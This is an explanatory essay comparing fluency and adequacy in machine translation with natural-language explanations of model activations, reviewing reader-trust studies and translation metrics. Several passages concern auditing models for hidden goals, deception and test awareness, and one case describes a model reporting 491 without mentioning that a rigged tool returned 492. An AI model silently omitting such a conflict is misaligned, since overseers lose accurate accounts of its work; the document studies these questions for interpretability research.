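# Why fluent explanations of model internals can score well while being inadequate

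## What explanations of model internals are, and what adequacy and fluency mean

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its researchers have recently developed several methods that produce short English explanations of what some part or state of a language model represents. These explanations are easy to read, but it is hard to check whether they are right. Machine translation researchers had a similar problem in the early 1990s, when they needed to grade English output with judges who could not read the original. They distinguished adequacy from fluency. Adequacy is how well a translation keeps the content of its source, without losing, changing or adding anything. Fluency is how natural and well formed the translation is, judged without looking at the source.

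### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It often has several dozen layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, usually thousands long, for each position in the text, and the next layer takes these lists as input. Researchers call each list an activation. It contains much of the information the model has computed about the text up to that position, but a person cannot tell what that information is by looking at the numbers.

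A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its output is one number. Early interpretability work looked for neurons that respond to one recognisable thing. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), researchers did find such neurons, notably in image models, but much of what a network represents turned out to be spread across many neurons. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so no single name fits them.

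For this reason attention moved to features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, that is, a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers, which can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the standard picture, in which an activation h is a weighted sum:

h = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + α₃f₃ + …

Each f is the direction of one feature, and each α is how strongly that feature is present. Models appear to use more features than the list has numbers, so the directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Because of the overlap, measuring one feature also picks up some noise from others.

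The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to copy activations through a very wide middle layer in which only a few units can be active at a time. Each unit then stands for one direction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards only accurate copying. A direction therefore need not match any idea that people have a word for. Hu and colleagues note that independently trained autoencoders can also divide the same activity into different features.

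### Labels, descriptions and answers

Researchers give neurons and features labels, such as "names of European capitals". A person or a language model writes each label by reading the texts on which the neuron or feature is most active and noting what they have in common. The label amounts to a claim about every text the model being studied might process.

A free description is about a single activation, at one position in one text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model, the verbalizer, to turn an activation into a few short paragraphs, and another to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs. Together the two models form a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

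Other researchers train a model to take an activation and a question, such as one about the user's occupation, and answer in English. These models are called activation oracles.

### Where adequacy and fluency come from

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began funding three machine translation projects in 1991: a statistical system at IBM, a largely knowledge-based one at a group of universities, and a mixed one at the company Dragon Systems. The agency needed to compare them, although they translated from different languages. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes what the evaluators tried. In 1992 a panel of professional translators graded the output on a scale modelled on one the government used for human translators. It was hard to recruit enough experts for a week or more of work, and even harder to get them to agree. The evaluators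 also had to alter the scale to cope with the number and nature of machine errors, and they gave up the panel.

The evaluators also gave up a comparison in which professional translators put English news articles into the source languages and the systems translated them back into English. The evaluators realised they could not tell whether a poor result came from the machine or from the human translation before it.

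The replacement was two simpler tasks for judges who read only English. To measure adequacy, the evaluators cut a professional translation into fragments, usually shorter than a sentence, and the judges marked from 1 to 5 how much of each fragment's information they could find in the machine's output. To measure fluency, the same judges marked from 1 to 5 whether each sentence of the output read like good English, without a correct translation to refer to. The evaluators converted each mark m to (m − 1)/4 and averaged the results over a passage's fragments for adequacy and its sentences for fluency. *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation* (White, 1995) says that adequacy concerns the content conveyed "regardless of the quality of the English", while fluency is judged without considering whether the information is correct.

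Machine translations at the time were visibly clumsy. In January 1994, the best Spanish system, SPANAM, scored 0.719 for adequacy and 0.520 for fluency, and the weakest, PANGLOSS, scored 0.377 and 0.176.

Judges in the ARPA method could not read French or Japanese, so they used a professional translation, the reference, in place of the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, argue that this measures something other than adequacy, because a reference is only one possible translation. Their example is the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves open whose proposal it was. If the human translator makes it Mohan's, a machine translation that keeps the ambiguity will look wrong, although it is closer to the source. On this view, an adequate translation also preserves what the source leaves undecided. The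 same should hold for explanations of model internals. If an activation is compatible with two readings, an explanation that picks one adds information that is not in the activation.

### An invented example

Suppose a model reads a passage ending "the treaty was signed in Vienna in", and its activation at the final "in" encodes a treaty, the city of Vienna and the prediction that a year comes next. The passage and the three explanations below are invented.

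| | Explanation | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | "Treaty, the signing it was Vienna, now number of year is coming." | Low | High: all the content is there |
| Wrong city | "The passage describes a treaty signed in Paris, and a year comes next." | High | Damaged: Paris replaces Vienna |
| Vague | "The passage concerns an event in European diplomatic history." | High | Low: nothing is false, but the treaty, the city and the year are missing |

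Anyone who reads English can fill in the fluency column, but they need the source to fill in the adequacy column. If the passage had been about a treaty signed in Paris, the wrong-city explanation would have been correct word for word, and just as fluent.

Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, describe readers who lack the source as judging a translation by its fluency and by whether its content seems reasonable. One of their examples comes from a talk about a fire that destroyed a film-maker's negatives but spared a film called "Sputnik". The machine translation "sputnik was downtown, didn't look, never touched" kept the main facts, but annotators found it hard to believe. They found it easier to believe a version that called the film "interactive" and lost the rest.

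Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, apply this distinction when they evaluate NLAs. Their judge of writing quality is given only the explanation, while their judge of factual support is also given the text that the model read. In one case, that text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart, but the explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The support judge could flag these names as false, but the writing judge could flag only that they contradicted one another, so it would not have had that objection to an explanation that used Kristopher Ellis throughout.

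### The same distinction in probabilities

Let x be the source and y the text written about it. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, use p(y), the probability of the text on its own, as a measure of fluency. Their measure of adequacy, which they call accuracy, is p(x|y), the probability of the source given the text. The source does not appear in p(y) at all. By contrast, p(x|y) is high only if someone who has the text could work back to this particular source. Bayes' rule connects the two:

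log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

For a given source, the last term is constant. Among candidate translations with about the same total, if one of the remaining terms is higher, the other must be lower. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with German versions of "I issued you a refund of the book." The version with "gab" (gave) has human ratings of 23.0 for accuracy and 25.0 for fluency. The version with "stellte … aus" (issued) has 25.0 for accuracy and 23.0 for fluency, because the verb is exact but its tense sounds formal. A third version falls between them on both ratings. Across a collection of sentences, adequacy and fluency often rise together, which may be why they are easy to confuse.

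A scorer that ranks texts by the sum in this formula can rank a fluent but inadequate text first, because a high enough p(y) makes up for a low p(x|y).

These quantities are idealisations. Lim and colleagues find that probabilities from a translation model only partly match human ratings. For example, a long sentence gets a lower p(y) than a short one even when both are idiomatic.

Lek and colleagues apply p(x|y) to interpretability as the distribution of activations compatible with an explanation. In the treaty example, the vague explanation fits activations from many passages, so little of the probability falls on the right one. The wrong-city explanation concentrates the probability in the wrong region, around treaties signed in Paris. The clumsy explanation concentrates it in the right region, if the reader can understand the English. Omissions and errors thus both lower p(x|y). The value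 also depends on the reader, since a model trained together with the verbalizer may recover an activation from wording that is false when read as ordinary English.

### How far the comparison with translation holds

The comparison treats the activation as the source and the explanation as its translation. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) gave an early version of it in *Translating Neuralese*. They studied artificial agents that play cooperative games by sending one another lists of numbers, and aimed to translate these messages into English. They defined a message's meaning as the belief it gives a listener about the speaker's situation, which is again a probability of the source given the text.

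They also showed why they did not define meaning by what the listener does. In their example, one language has a word for each of three shapes, and another distinguishes only "few" sides from "many". A listener who speaks the second language must pull a lever according to the size of the shape. For a hexagon, "many" gives the listener the most accurate belief, but only "few" guarantees that they pull the correct lever. A translator who aims at successful action would therefore have to mislead the listener. An explanation can likewise help someone predict a model's behaviour while giving a false account of its state.

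The comparison with translation fails in several ways. The most basic, which Andreas and colleagues already recognized, is that there are no bilingual speakers. People who disagree about a German sentence can ask someone who reads German, but nobody can read activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that there is no general ground truth for what an activation encodes. Researchers therefore have to check explanations indirectly, through the input text, experiments on the model, or probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read one property from activations.

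References are also scarce, and the ones that exist are questionable. Before the main NLA training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prepare the verbalizer with summaries that the model Claude writes of the text up to the chosen position. Claude has seen that text but not the activation, whereas a person who writes a reference translation has read the source.

Finally, an activation may hold content that no available sentence expresses. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that machines form concepts that people have no words for. They cite the 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised experts and seems to reflect a pattern that nobody has yet described. They concede that a long enough description might always express such a concept, but say it would be cumbersome. They also cite work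 in which other researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn a concept that has no name. A low adequacy score may therefore reflect the limits of a few paragraphs of English as much as a misreading by the verbalizer.

### Three things an explanation can be faithful to

Even translators between human languages have to choose what to be faithful to. Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Interpreting*, note that professional interpreters put what a speaker meant above what the speaker said, and will correct "million" to "billion" if the context makes the slip clear. An explanation of an activation can be faithful to the input text, to what the activation encodes, or to what the model goes on to use. If the activation is the source, adequacy means faithfulness to what it encodes, but the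 literature uses similar words for all three. Lek and colleagues check claims against the input text. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, asks whether a claim is true of the activation and explicitly sets aside later computation. Šekrst and Geld consider an explanation faithful if the role it attributes to a state is the role that state plays in producing the output.

An activation may not encode everything in the input text. Dingeto tested a released NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B and found that probes recovered specific facts in the text with about 6% accuracy after correction for chance, and its gist with about 18%. Dingeto concludes that the specifics are largely absent from the activation. This may be somewhat too strong, because the model's own output layer does pick up such specifics. Still, when a passage contains the word "Vienna", the activation a word later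 may not encode it. An activation can also encode something that the text does not contain. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA explanations referred to Russian before any plausible cue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later traced the behaviour to faulty training data. The claim "The user is Russian" had no support in the text but was apparently a fair account of the activation.

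Content can also be present in an activation and make little difference to the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small, two-layer models to match closing brackets to their openers in nested strings. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could read the nesting depth from the activations (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth), yet removing the directions that carried it did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from the closing bracket to its opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Further tests suggested that depth does help to direct that link, so the result does not show that depth is unused. Similarly, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between concepts were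 readable from the activations of a full-size model, Qwen3 14B, but the directions that encoded them had only a weak effect on its predictions.

Researchers have to intervene on a model's internals to show that the model uses a feature. Šekrst and Geld's standard example comes from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated a Texas feature and answered "Austin". When the researchers in that earlier work replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

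Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test of Claude Opus 4.6 in which all three objects differ. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The statement "The tool returned 492" is true of the input text. The model's activations held features for both results, one for numbers ending in 91 and one for those ending in 92. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, indicated that the model drew mainly on the 491 it had computed before it called the tool. An explanation that mentioned only the tool's result would have matched the transcript without explaining why the model answered 491.

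## Why readers trust fluent text that has lost the meaning

People who use machine translation without knowing the source language have long had to decide whether to trust text they cannot check, as readers of explanations do now. In October 2017, for example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". Martindale and colleagues note in their work on believability that the officers chose not to consult an Arabic speaker.

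### Experiments with readers of translations

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, ran what appears to be the first study of how translation errors affect users' trust. Their 89 participants, all adults in the United States, each read five translated news passages that supposedly came from one system. After each passage, they rated their trust in that translation and in the system, and answered a simple question about what it said. They then saw a human translation and rated their trust again. Everyone saw the same good translations of the first, second, third and fifth passages. The fourth passage was also the same for everyone, but 29 people saw a good translation of it, 28 saw a fluent one with the wrong meaning, and 32 saw a clumsy one that kept more of the meaning.

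The clumsy translation reduced readers' trust in the system more than the misleading one did. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading translation to do the most damage, because its readers would find out that they had believed something false. Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 among people who saw the clumsy translation, and recovered as soon as they saw a good one. It fell by only 0.21 among people who saw the misleading translation, which was not significantly different from the control group. Their trust in the misleading passage itself was 3.00 before they saw the human translation and 3.11 afterwards, a difference easily explained by chance.

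This was a pilot study with one passage per condition. Nobody checked whether participants had understood the human translation, so some may never have noticed that the machine had misled them. The clumsy passage was also hard to follow. About half of the people who answered all the other comprehension questions correctly got the one about this passage wrong. Some of the lost trust may therefore have been a sensible response to a text they could not understand.

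Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, gave readers a decision to make. They recruited 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., and asked them to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost there. Each visitor saw four Spanish messages with English translations. For each message they rated the translation, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and rated their confidence. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly. The first and last translations were correct. The two in the middle contained one of three kinds of error:

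| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Fluency error | "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol" (for "tree") |
| Adequacy error that did not affect the choice | "There were several girls in glasses" (for "several small screens"), with pictures that still led to the right answer |
| Adequacy error that did affect the choice | The same sentence, with a picture of a girl in glasses as the wrong answer |

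The 36 visitors who knew Spanish well noticed all three kinds of error, and the errors did not make their choices worse. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed the fluency errors but neither kind of adequacy error. The 63 who knew no Spanish noticed none of the errors. Both the second and third groups chose the wrong picture more often when the error was relevant to the choice.

The visitors who did not know Spanish were less confident in their choices than the Spanish speakers were, which suggests that they did not simply believe what they read. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such readers over-rely on translations because they cannot assess them and have no other source of information. Visitors who had chosen wrongly because of a translation error were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but this did not help those who could not read Spanish well.

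The visitors without Spanish missed even the fluency errors, although English speakers had been able to spot them when the researchers tested the materials. This does not fit the idea that readers mark down whatever sounds wrong, but the group was small and split across three conditions, so the result may not mean much. Across the whole sample, willingness to use the system again was still lowest after fluency errors, averaging 2.81 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.00 after harmless adequacy errors and 2.90 after harmful ones. The gaps are small, but they suggest that adequacy errors reduce trust mainly when people experience the consequences, which readers of explanations rarely do.

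### How often fluent output is inadequate

Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, tried to count these errors automatically. They called a machine translation h, with reference r, fluently inadequate if it met two conditions:

fluency(h) > τ_f and adequacy(h, r) < τ_a

τ_f and τ_a are the thresholds for fluency and adequacy. The fluency score depended on how predictable each word was from the four words before it. The adequacy score combined a count of words and phrases shared with the reference with a measure of how similar the words were in meaning. The researchers set τ_f so that 90% of human translations would count as fluent. To set τ_a, they paired human translations of different sentences at random and chose the value at which 99% of these mismatched pairs would count as inadequate.

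They applied the test to 36 systems that translated TED talks into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean or Russian. Half were neural networks, and half were older statistical systems, which assemble a translation from phrases seen in training. In every system, fewer than 2% of the segments (mostly single sentences) were fluently inadequate. This is probably an overestimate, because only about 61% of the segments that the fluency measure accepted had also been rated fluent by people.

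The neural systems consistently did worse than the statistical ones, especially when their training text was unlike the TED talks being translated. One Chinese segment means "Crow parents also teach their children these kinds of skills." A neural system trained on general text translated it as "i'm afraid i'm not going to have to go to bed". The statistical system trained on the same text produced "parents also teach their children the skills like this ?", which is clumsy but recognisable. After further training on TED talks, the neural system produced "and their parents also taught their children how to do it".

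The test was designed to find errors as gross as the one about going to bed. A translation that replaced Vienna with Paris would almost certainly pass as adequate, because it would share nearly all its words with the reference. Martindale and colleagues later had professional translators rate the output of three of the neural systems, and the translators found 22% of the inadequate segments believable. This figure is not comparable with the 2%, because it is a share of the inadequate segments alone, and the later study counted a segment as inadequate if it scored below the annotators' own average, as about half of all segments did. Believability correlated more strongly with fluency (0.94) than with adequacy (0.73), and the translators found 93% of the fluent segments believable, compared with 10% of the disfluent ones.

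All of these systems are now out of date. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) reports that people increasingly translate with general-purpose language models, often inside other tools where they may not realise that text has been translated. It cites estimates from 2021 that machine translation had more than a billion users, 99.97% of whom were not professional translators. The 2% figure may be too high or too low for current systems, which make fewer gross errors but also produce less of the broken English that readers used to take as a warning.

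### Why fluency is a tempting cue

Readers without the source rely on fluency partly because it is often a good guide to adequacy. Lim and colleagues used a translation model's probabilities to measure both qualities in three collections of translations, and found correlations between 0.63 and 0.69. Among translations of the same sentence, however, the correlation was usually negative. A correlation that reverses when the data are split into groups is an example of Simpson's paradox.

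The invented scores below show how it works. Each cell gives fluency first and adequacy second, out of 100.

| Source sentence | Translation A | Translation B | Translation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 / 96 | 93 / 93 | 96 / 90 |
| Medium | 70 / 76 | 73 / 73 | 76 / 70 |
| Hard | 50 / 56 | 53 / 53 | 56 / 50 |

Over all nine translations, the correlation between fluency and adequacy is 0.96, because both fall as the sentences get harder. Someone who sees one translation of each sentence will find that the more fluent ones are also more adequate, and will learn to rely on fluency. But among the three translations of any one sentence, the correlation is −1. If the same reader picks the most fluent of the three, they get translation C every time, with an average adequacy of 70, while the least fluent, A, averages 76.

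When Lim and colleagues used human ratings, the trade-off within sentences still appeared in both collections that had them. Across sentences, however, the correlation was 0.40 for machine translations and −0.09 for translations by trainee translators. So fluency is not always a useful cue, even across different sentences.

Lim and colleagues also ran simulations with random numbers in place of sentences. In the simplest one, there was no trade-off for a typical source, and the trade-off became stronger as the source became more unusual. This makes sense for language too, because the most natural wording is often right when the content is ordinary. But if a treaty was signed in a small town, "signed in Vienna" may read better and be wrong. Researchers who audit a model are often looking for unusual states, where a preference for natural wording would do the most harm.

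Candidate explanations for one activation resemble a row of the table, because they share a source and differ only in wording. NLAs show some sign of a similar conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing quality of NLA explanations fell steadily over training, while the explanations became more informative in tests with known answers. Someone who chose a version of the verbalizer by its writing quality would tend to pick an early, less informative one.

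### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers who study explanations of AI decisions draw a similar distinction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Plausibility is closer to believability than to fluency, since it also depends on whether the content seems reasonable. One translation in the believability study, "we need a human body. we should eat it.", was fluent but not believable.

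In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. They say a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people is likely to produce one, because it learns to sound like them and nothing guarantees that its output is faithful. The verbalizer in an NLA is first trained in a similar way, on summaries written by Claude, but is then trained further to help rebuild activations.

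Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg are just as wary of testing whether explanations help people make better decisions. They imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

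They do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they ask for a graded measure of faithfulness. Researchers have not yet agreed on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

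Plausible explanations may still be more faithful on average. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared several models on two tasks, using GPT-4o to rate plausibility and interventions on the models' activations to measure faithfulness. Models that gave more plausible explanations tended to give more faithful ones, though the sample was small. This resembles the correlation across a whole collection of translations, but it does not show that the more plausible of two explanations for the same decision is the more faithful one.

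### Experiments with readers of model explanations

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested how well people understand the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. The researchers measured which steps influenced later ones by changing the text and observing the effect, then asked people to pick out the influential step. People were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Even on the questions where people agreed most, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time. Agreement among readers is therefore weak evidence that they have understood what the model did.

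*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often people accept wrong answers. It defines false trust as the share of answers that a person judged correct but that were in fact wrong:

false trust = (answers judged correct but actually wrong) / (all answers judged correct)

Participants who saw the model's reasoning judged 64.5% of the answers to be correct, but 41.9% of those were wrong. For participants who saw a summary of the reasoning, the figures were 58.5% and 43.6%, so in each group about a quarter of all answers were wrong but accepted. These rates depend on how many wrong answers the researchers included, so the comparison between conditions matters more than the absolute numbers. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer.

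Explanations also affect how well people feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants saw visualisations of how an AI system had reached its output, with or without text written by a language model. The text increased their sense of understanding, which accounted for an increase in their trust. The study measured perceived understanding, which the highlighting system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined could also raise.

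Readers can evaluate an explanation and still trust it because it matches what they already believe. In interviews for *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), people looked at the words that a model had used to detect fake reviews. Given only the words, they often made up explanations that had no basis in the model's behaviour. When a language model supplied explanations, they considered them carefully and accepted the ones that matched their own rules of thumb. Readers who judge explanations this way would reject a faithful account of a model that reasons in an unfamiliar way.

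### Explanations taken as testimony

These experiments concern answers and decisions, which someone can often check by other means. Šekrst and Geld argue that explanations of activations put readers in a harder position, because readers will treat them as testimony, or statements accepted on the speaker's word. For example, nobody else can verify someone's claim that cilantro tastes like soap to them. We accept it because people are generally reliable about how things taste to them, and what they say has a long-standing connection to the experience.

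No one has established such a connection for a verbalizer. It is a separate model that interprets a stored activation afterwards, even when its text reads like a first-person report. In their view, a successful reconstruction doesn't establish the connection either, because a sentence can identify a state without describing it correctly. Fluency isn't a sign of reliability here, because the verbalizer's true and false statements read much the same. A training penalty keeps its wording close to the style it learned from Claude's summaries.

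People can also give fluent but false accounts of themselves. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2005 experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many participants did not notice, and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. A later analysis found few differences in language between these explanations and those for genuine choices. The experimenters could identify the false ones only because they had a separate record of each choice.

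The way developers present a method can encourage readers to take its output as testimony. Anthropic's public announcement of its method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Some news outlets then reported that the method reveals what models actually think. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read such reports might accept an explanation as a confession, or treat the absence of an incriminating explanation as proof of innocence.

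The developers do not recommend reading explanations this way. In the same announcement, Anthropic warns that explanations can be wrong, and says it reads them for their themes and tries to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. Tests on ordinary text by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support this advice. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details. For example, an explanation might correctly identify a passage as being about a Korean dynasty but name a historical source that the passage does not mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true. The researchers used other methods to check the findings in their own case studies.

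This is a reasonable answer for claims about the input text, which anyone who has the text can check. Themes are safer to trust partly because they are less specific, and a capable model can often guess them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say explicitly that the evidence does not extend to claims about what the model is thinking, the claims auditors most want to rely on.

Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to check explanations against independent evidence works best where people need it least. Researchers can find such evidence for ordinary behaviour, but there may be none for a hidden goal or a deliberate deception. One example they discuss is the claim that a model privately suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, and explanations that mentioned testing generally became less common, as one would expect if the claim were true. Šekrst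 and Geld reply that the same change would have occurred if the model's state only tracked how artificial a prompt looked. They think the check confirms that the model has some state that distinguishes tests from real use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested.

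## How automatic translation scores work and how they are gamed

People who cannot judge a text for themselves can look at a score instead. Translation researchers have relied on automatic scores, called metrics, for more than twenty years because human judgement is slow. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the human evaluation at WMT, a yearly conference that compares translation systems. English to Japanese alone required 7,182 annotations at an average of 89 seconds each, or about 178 hours. Few research groups can spend that long every time they change a system, so they compare versions by metric scores. Increasingly, they also use metrics to train systems and choose their outputs, which makes the scores less reliable.

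### Counting shared words

The best-known metric is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues published in 2002. It measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, and does not use the source text.

Let p₁ be the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, and let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the same share for runs of two, three and four words. A word counts only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a system gains nothing by repeating "the". BLEU multiplies the average of these shares by a length penalty B:

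BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

For a translation of c words and a reference of r words, B is 1 if c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Without B, a system could score well by producing only the few words it was most likely to get right.

Suppose the reference translation is "the committee did not approve the plan in March". One translation drops "not", which reverses the meaning. Another keeps the meaning but changes the wording.

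| | "the committee did approve the plan in March" | "the panel rejected the plan in March" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words (p₁) | 8/8 | 5/7 |
| Runs of two (p₂) | 6/7 | 3/6 |
| Runs of three (p₃) | 4/6 | 2/5 |
| Runs of four (p₄) | 2/5 | 1/4 |
| Fourth root of the product | 0.691 | 0.435 |
| Length penalty (B) | e^(1 − 9/8) = 0.882 | e^(1 − 9/7) = 0.751 |
| BLEU | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The translation with the reversed meaning scores almost twice as high as the correct one. Every word in it appears in the reference, and leaving out "not" only breaks a few of the longer matching word sequences and adds a small length penalty.

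BLEU also penalizes harmless and harmful substitutions equally. "The committee did not endorse the plan in March" and "the committee did not reject the plan in March" both score 0.60, because each differs from the reference by one word in the same place. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) describes penalizing an antonym no more than a synonym as a typical weakness of older metrics.

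Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets, where the counts from all the sentences go into one calculation and some differences in wording average out. But a larger test set does not help catch a system that regularly drops "not", because each of these errors still lowers the score only slightly. A related metric, chrF, counts shared runs of letters instead of words, so it penalizes different word endings less, but it also measures overlap with the reference.

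### Learned metrics and quality estimation

Newer metrics are neural networks that predict the rating a person would give. The most widely used is COMET, from 2020. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that COMET uses a pretrained multilingual language model to turn the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, from which a smaller network predicts a score. COMET's developers train it on human ratings, which are either single scores on a continuous scale or totals calculated from the errors that annotators found. A later version, XCOMET, also marks errors in the translation.

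Google's MetricX predicts a translation's error score from 0 to 25, where 0 is best. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a version built on the language model Gemma 3 and trained on several kinds of human rating at once. A label in the input indicates which kind to predict.

These metrics compare meanings and not just words, so they should give credit for "rejected" in place of "did not approve". They agree with human ratings better than BLEU does.

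Quality estimation metrics predict a translation's rating from the source and the translation alone, without a reference. CometKiwi is the reference-free version of COMET, and MetricX can also run without a reference. GEMBA prompts a general-purpose language model to grade the translation. Researchers usually present quality estimation as a substitute for when no reference exists, but Gain and colleagues argue that it should be the main way to measure adequacy, with any reference as supporting evidence.

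### How much the metrics depend on the source

COMET takes the source as an input, but the source may still have little effect on the score. In August 2026, Gain and colleagues reported a test of this on 6,902 good translations in 14 translation directions. They scored each translation with its own source and reference, then with the source replaced by an unrelated one, and then with the reference replaced by an unrelated one. If a metric measures adequacy, its score should change most when the source is replaced, because the text is then no longer a translation of the source.

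| Metric | Correct inputs | Source replaced | Reference replaced | Effect of reference ÷ effect of source | Examples where the reference had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.43 | 99.54% |
| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.50 | 96.18% |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 1.34 | 74.91% |

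With an unrelated source, COMET still gave these texts an average of 0.84, only slightly less than before, though the score fell in 98% of cases. Replacing the reference changed the score over ten times as much. The larger and newer metrics depend much more on the source, but the reference still has the greater effect overall. For MetricX, the reference had 1.68 times the effect of the source for translations into English, and about the same effect (0.99 times) for translations out of English.

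This test uses combinations that would never occur in practice. In a metric's training data, the reference nearly always matches the source, and the reference is easier to compare with the translation because they are in the same language. Relying on the reference may be the best way to predict human ratings. Gain and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models graded translations more accurately when they had a reference, while adding the source sometimes made them less accurate. Relying on the reference is harmful when it is wrong or specifies something the source leaves open, because a metric that hardly depends on the source cannot correct for this.

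The metrics also don't depend on every detail of the reference. *REBEAL* (2026) deliberately corrupted references and scored translations against them. Swapping names in the references raised chrF scores and left XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL scores about the same or slightly lower. With references in the wrong language, XCOMET-XXL's score for English to German fell to 0.24 on the longest segments but was 0.83 on the shortest, barely different from normal. The result for names is more worrying, because a reference in the wrong language may still have the right meaning. It suggests that these metrics measure whether two texts are broadly about the same thing and give little weight to who or what the texts mention.

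### Choosing a translation by its score

A metric's weaknesses matter more when a system uses it to choose what to output. One common method is minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system generates a set S of candidate translations for a source x, and scores each candidate h by treating the other candidates as references:

score(h) = average of u(x, h, h′) over all h′ in S

Here u is the metric. The system outputs the candidate with the highest average score, which is the one most similar to the others by that metric. If the metric fails to detect some kind of error, the system can output a candidate with that error.

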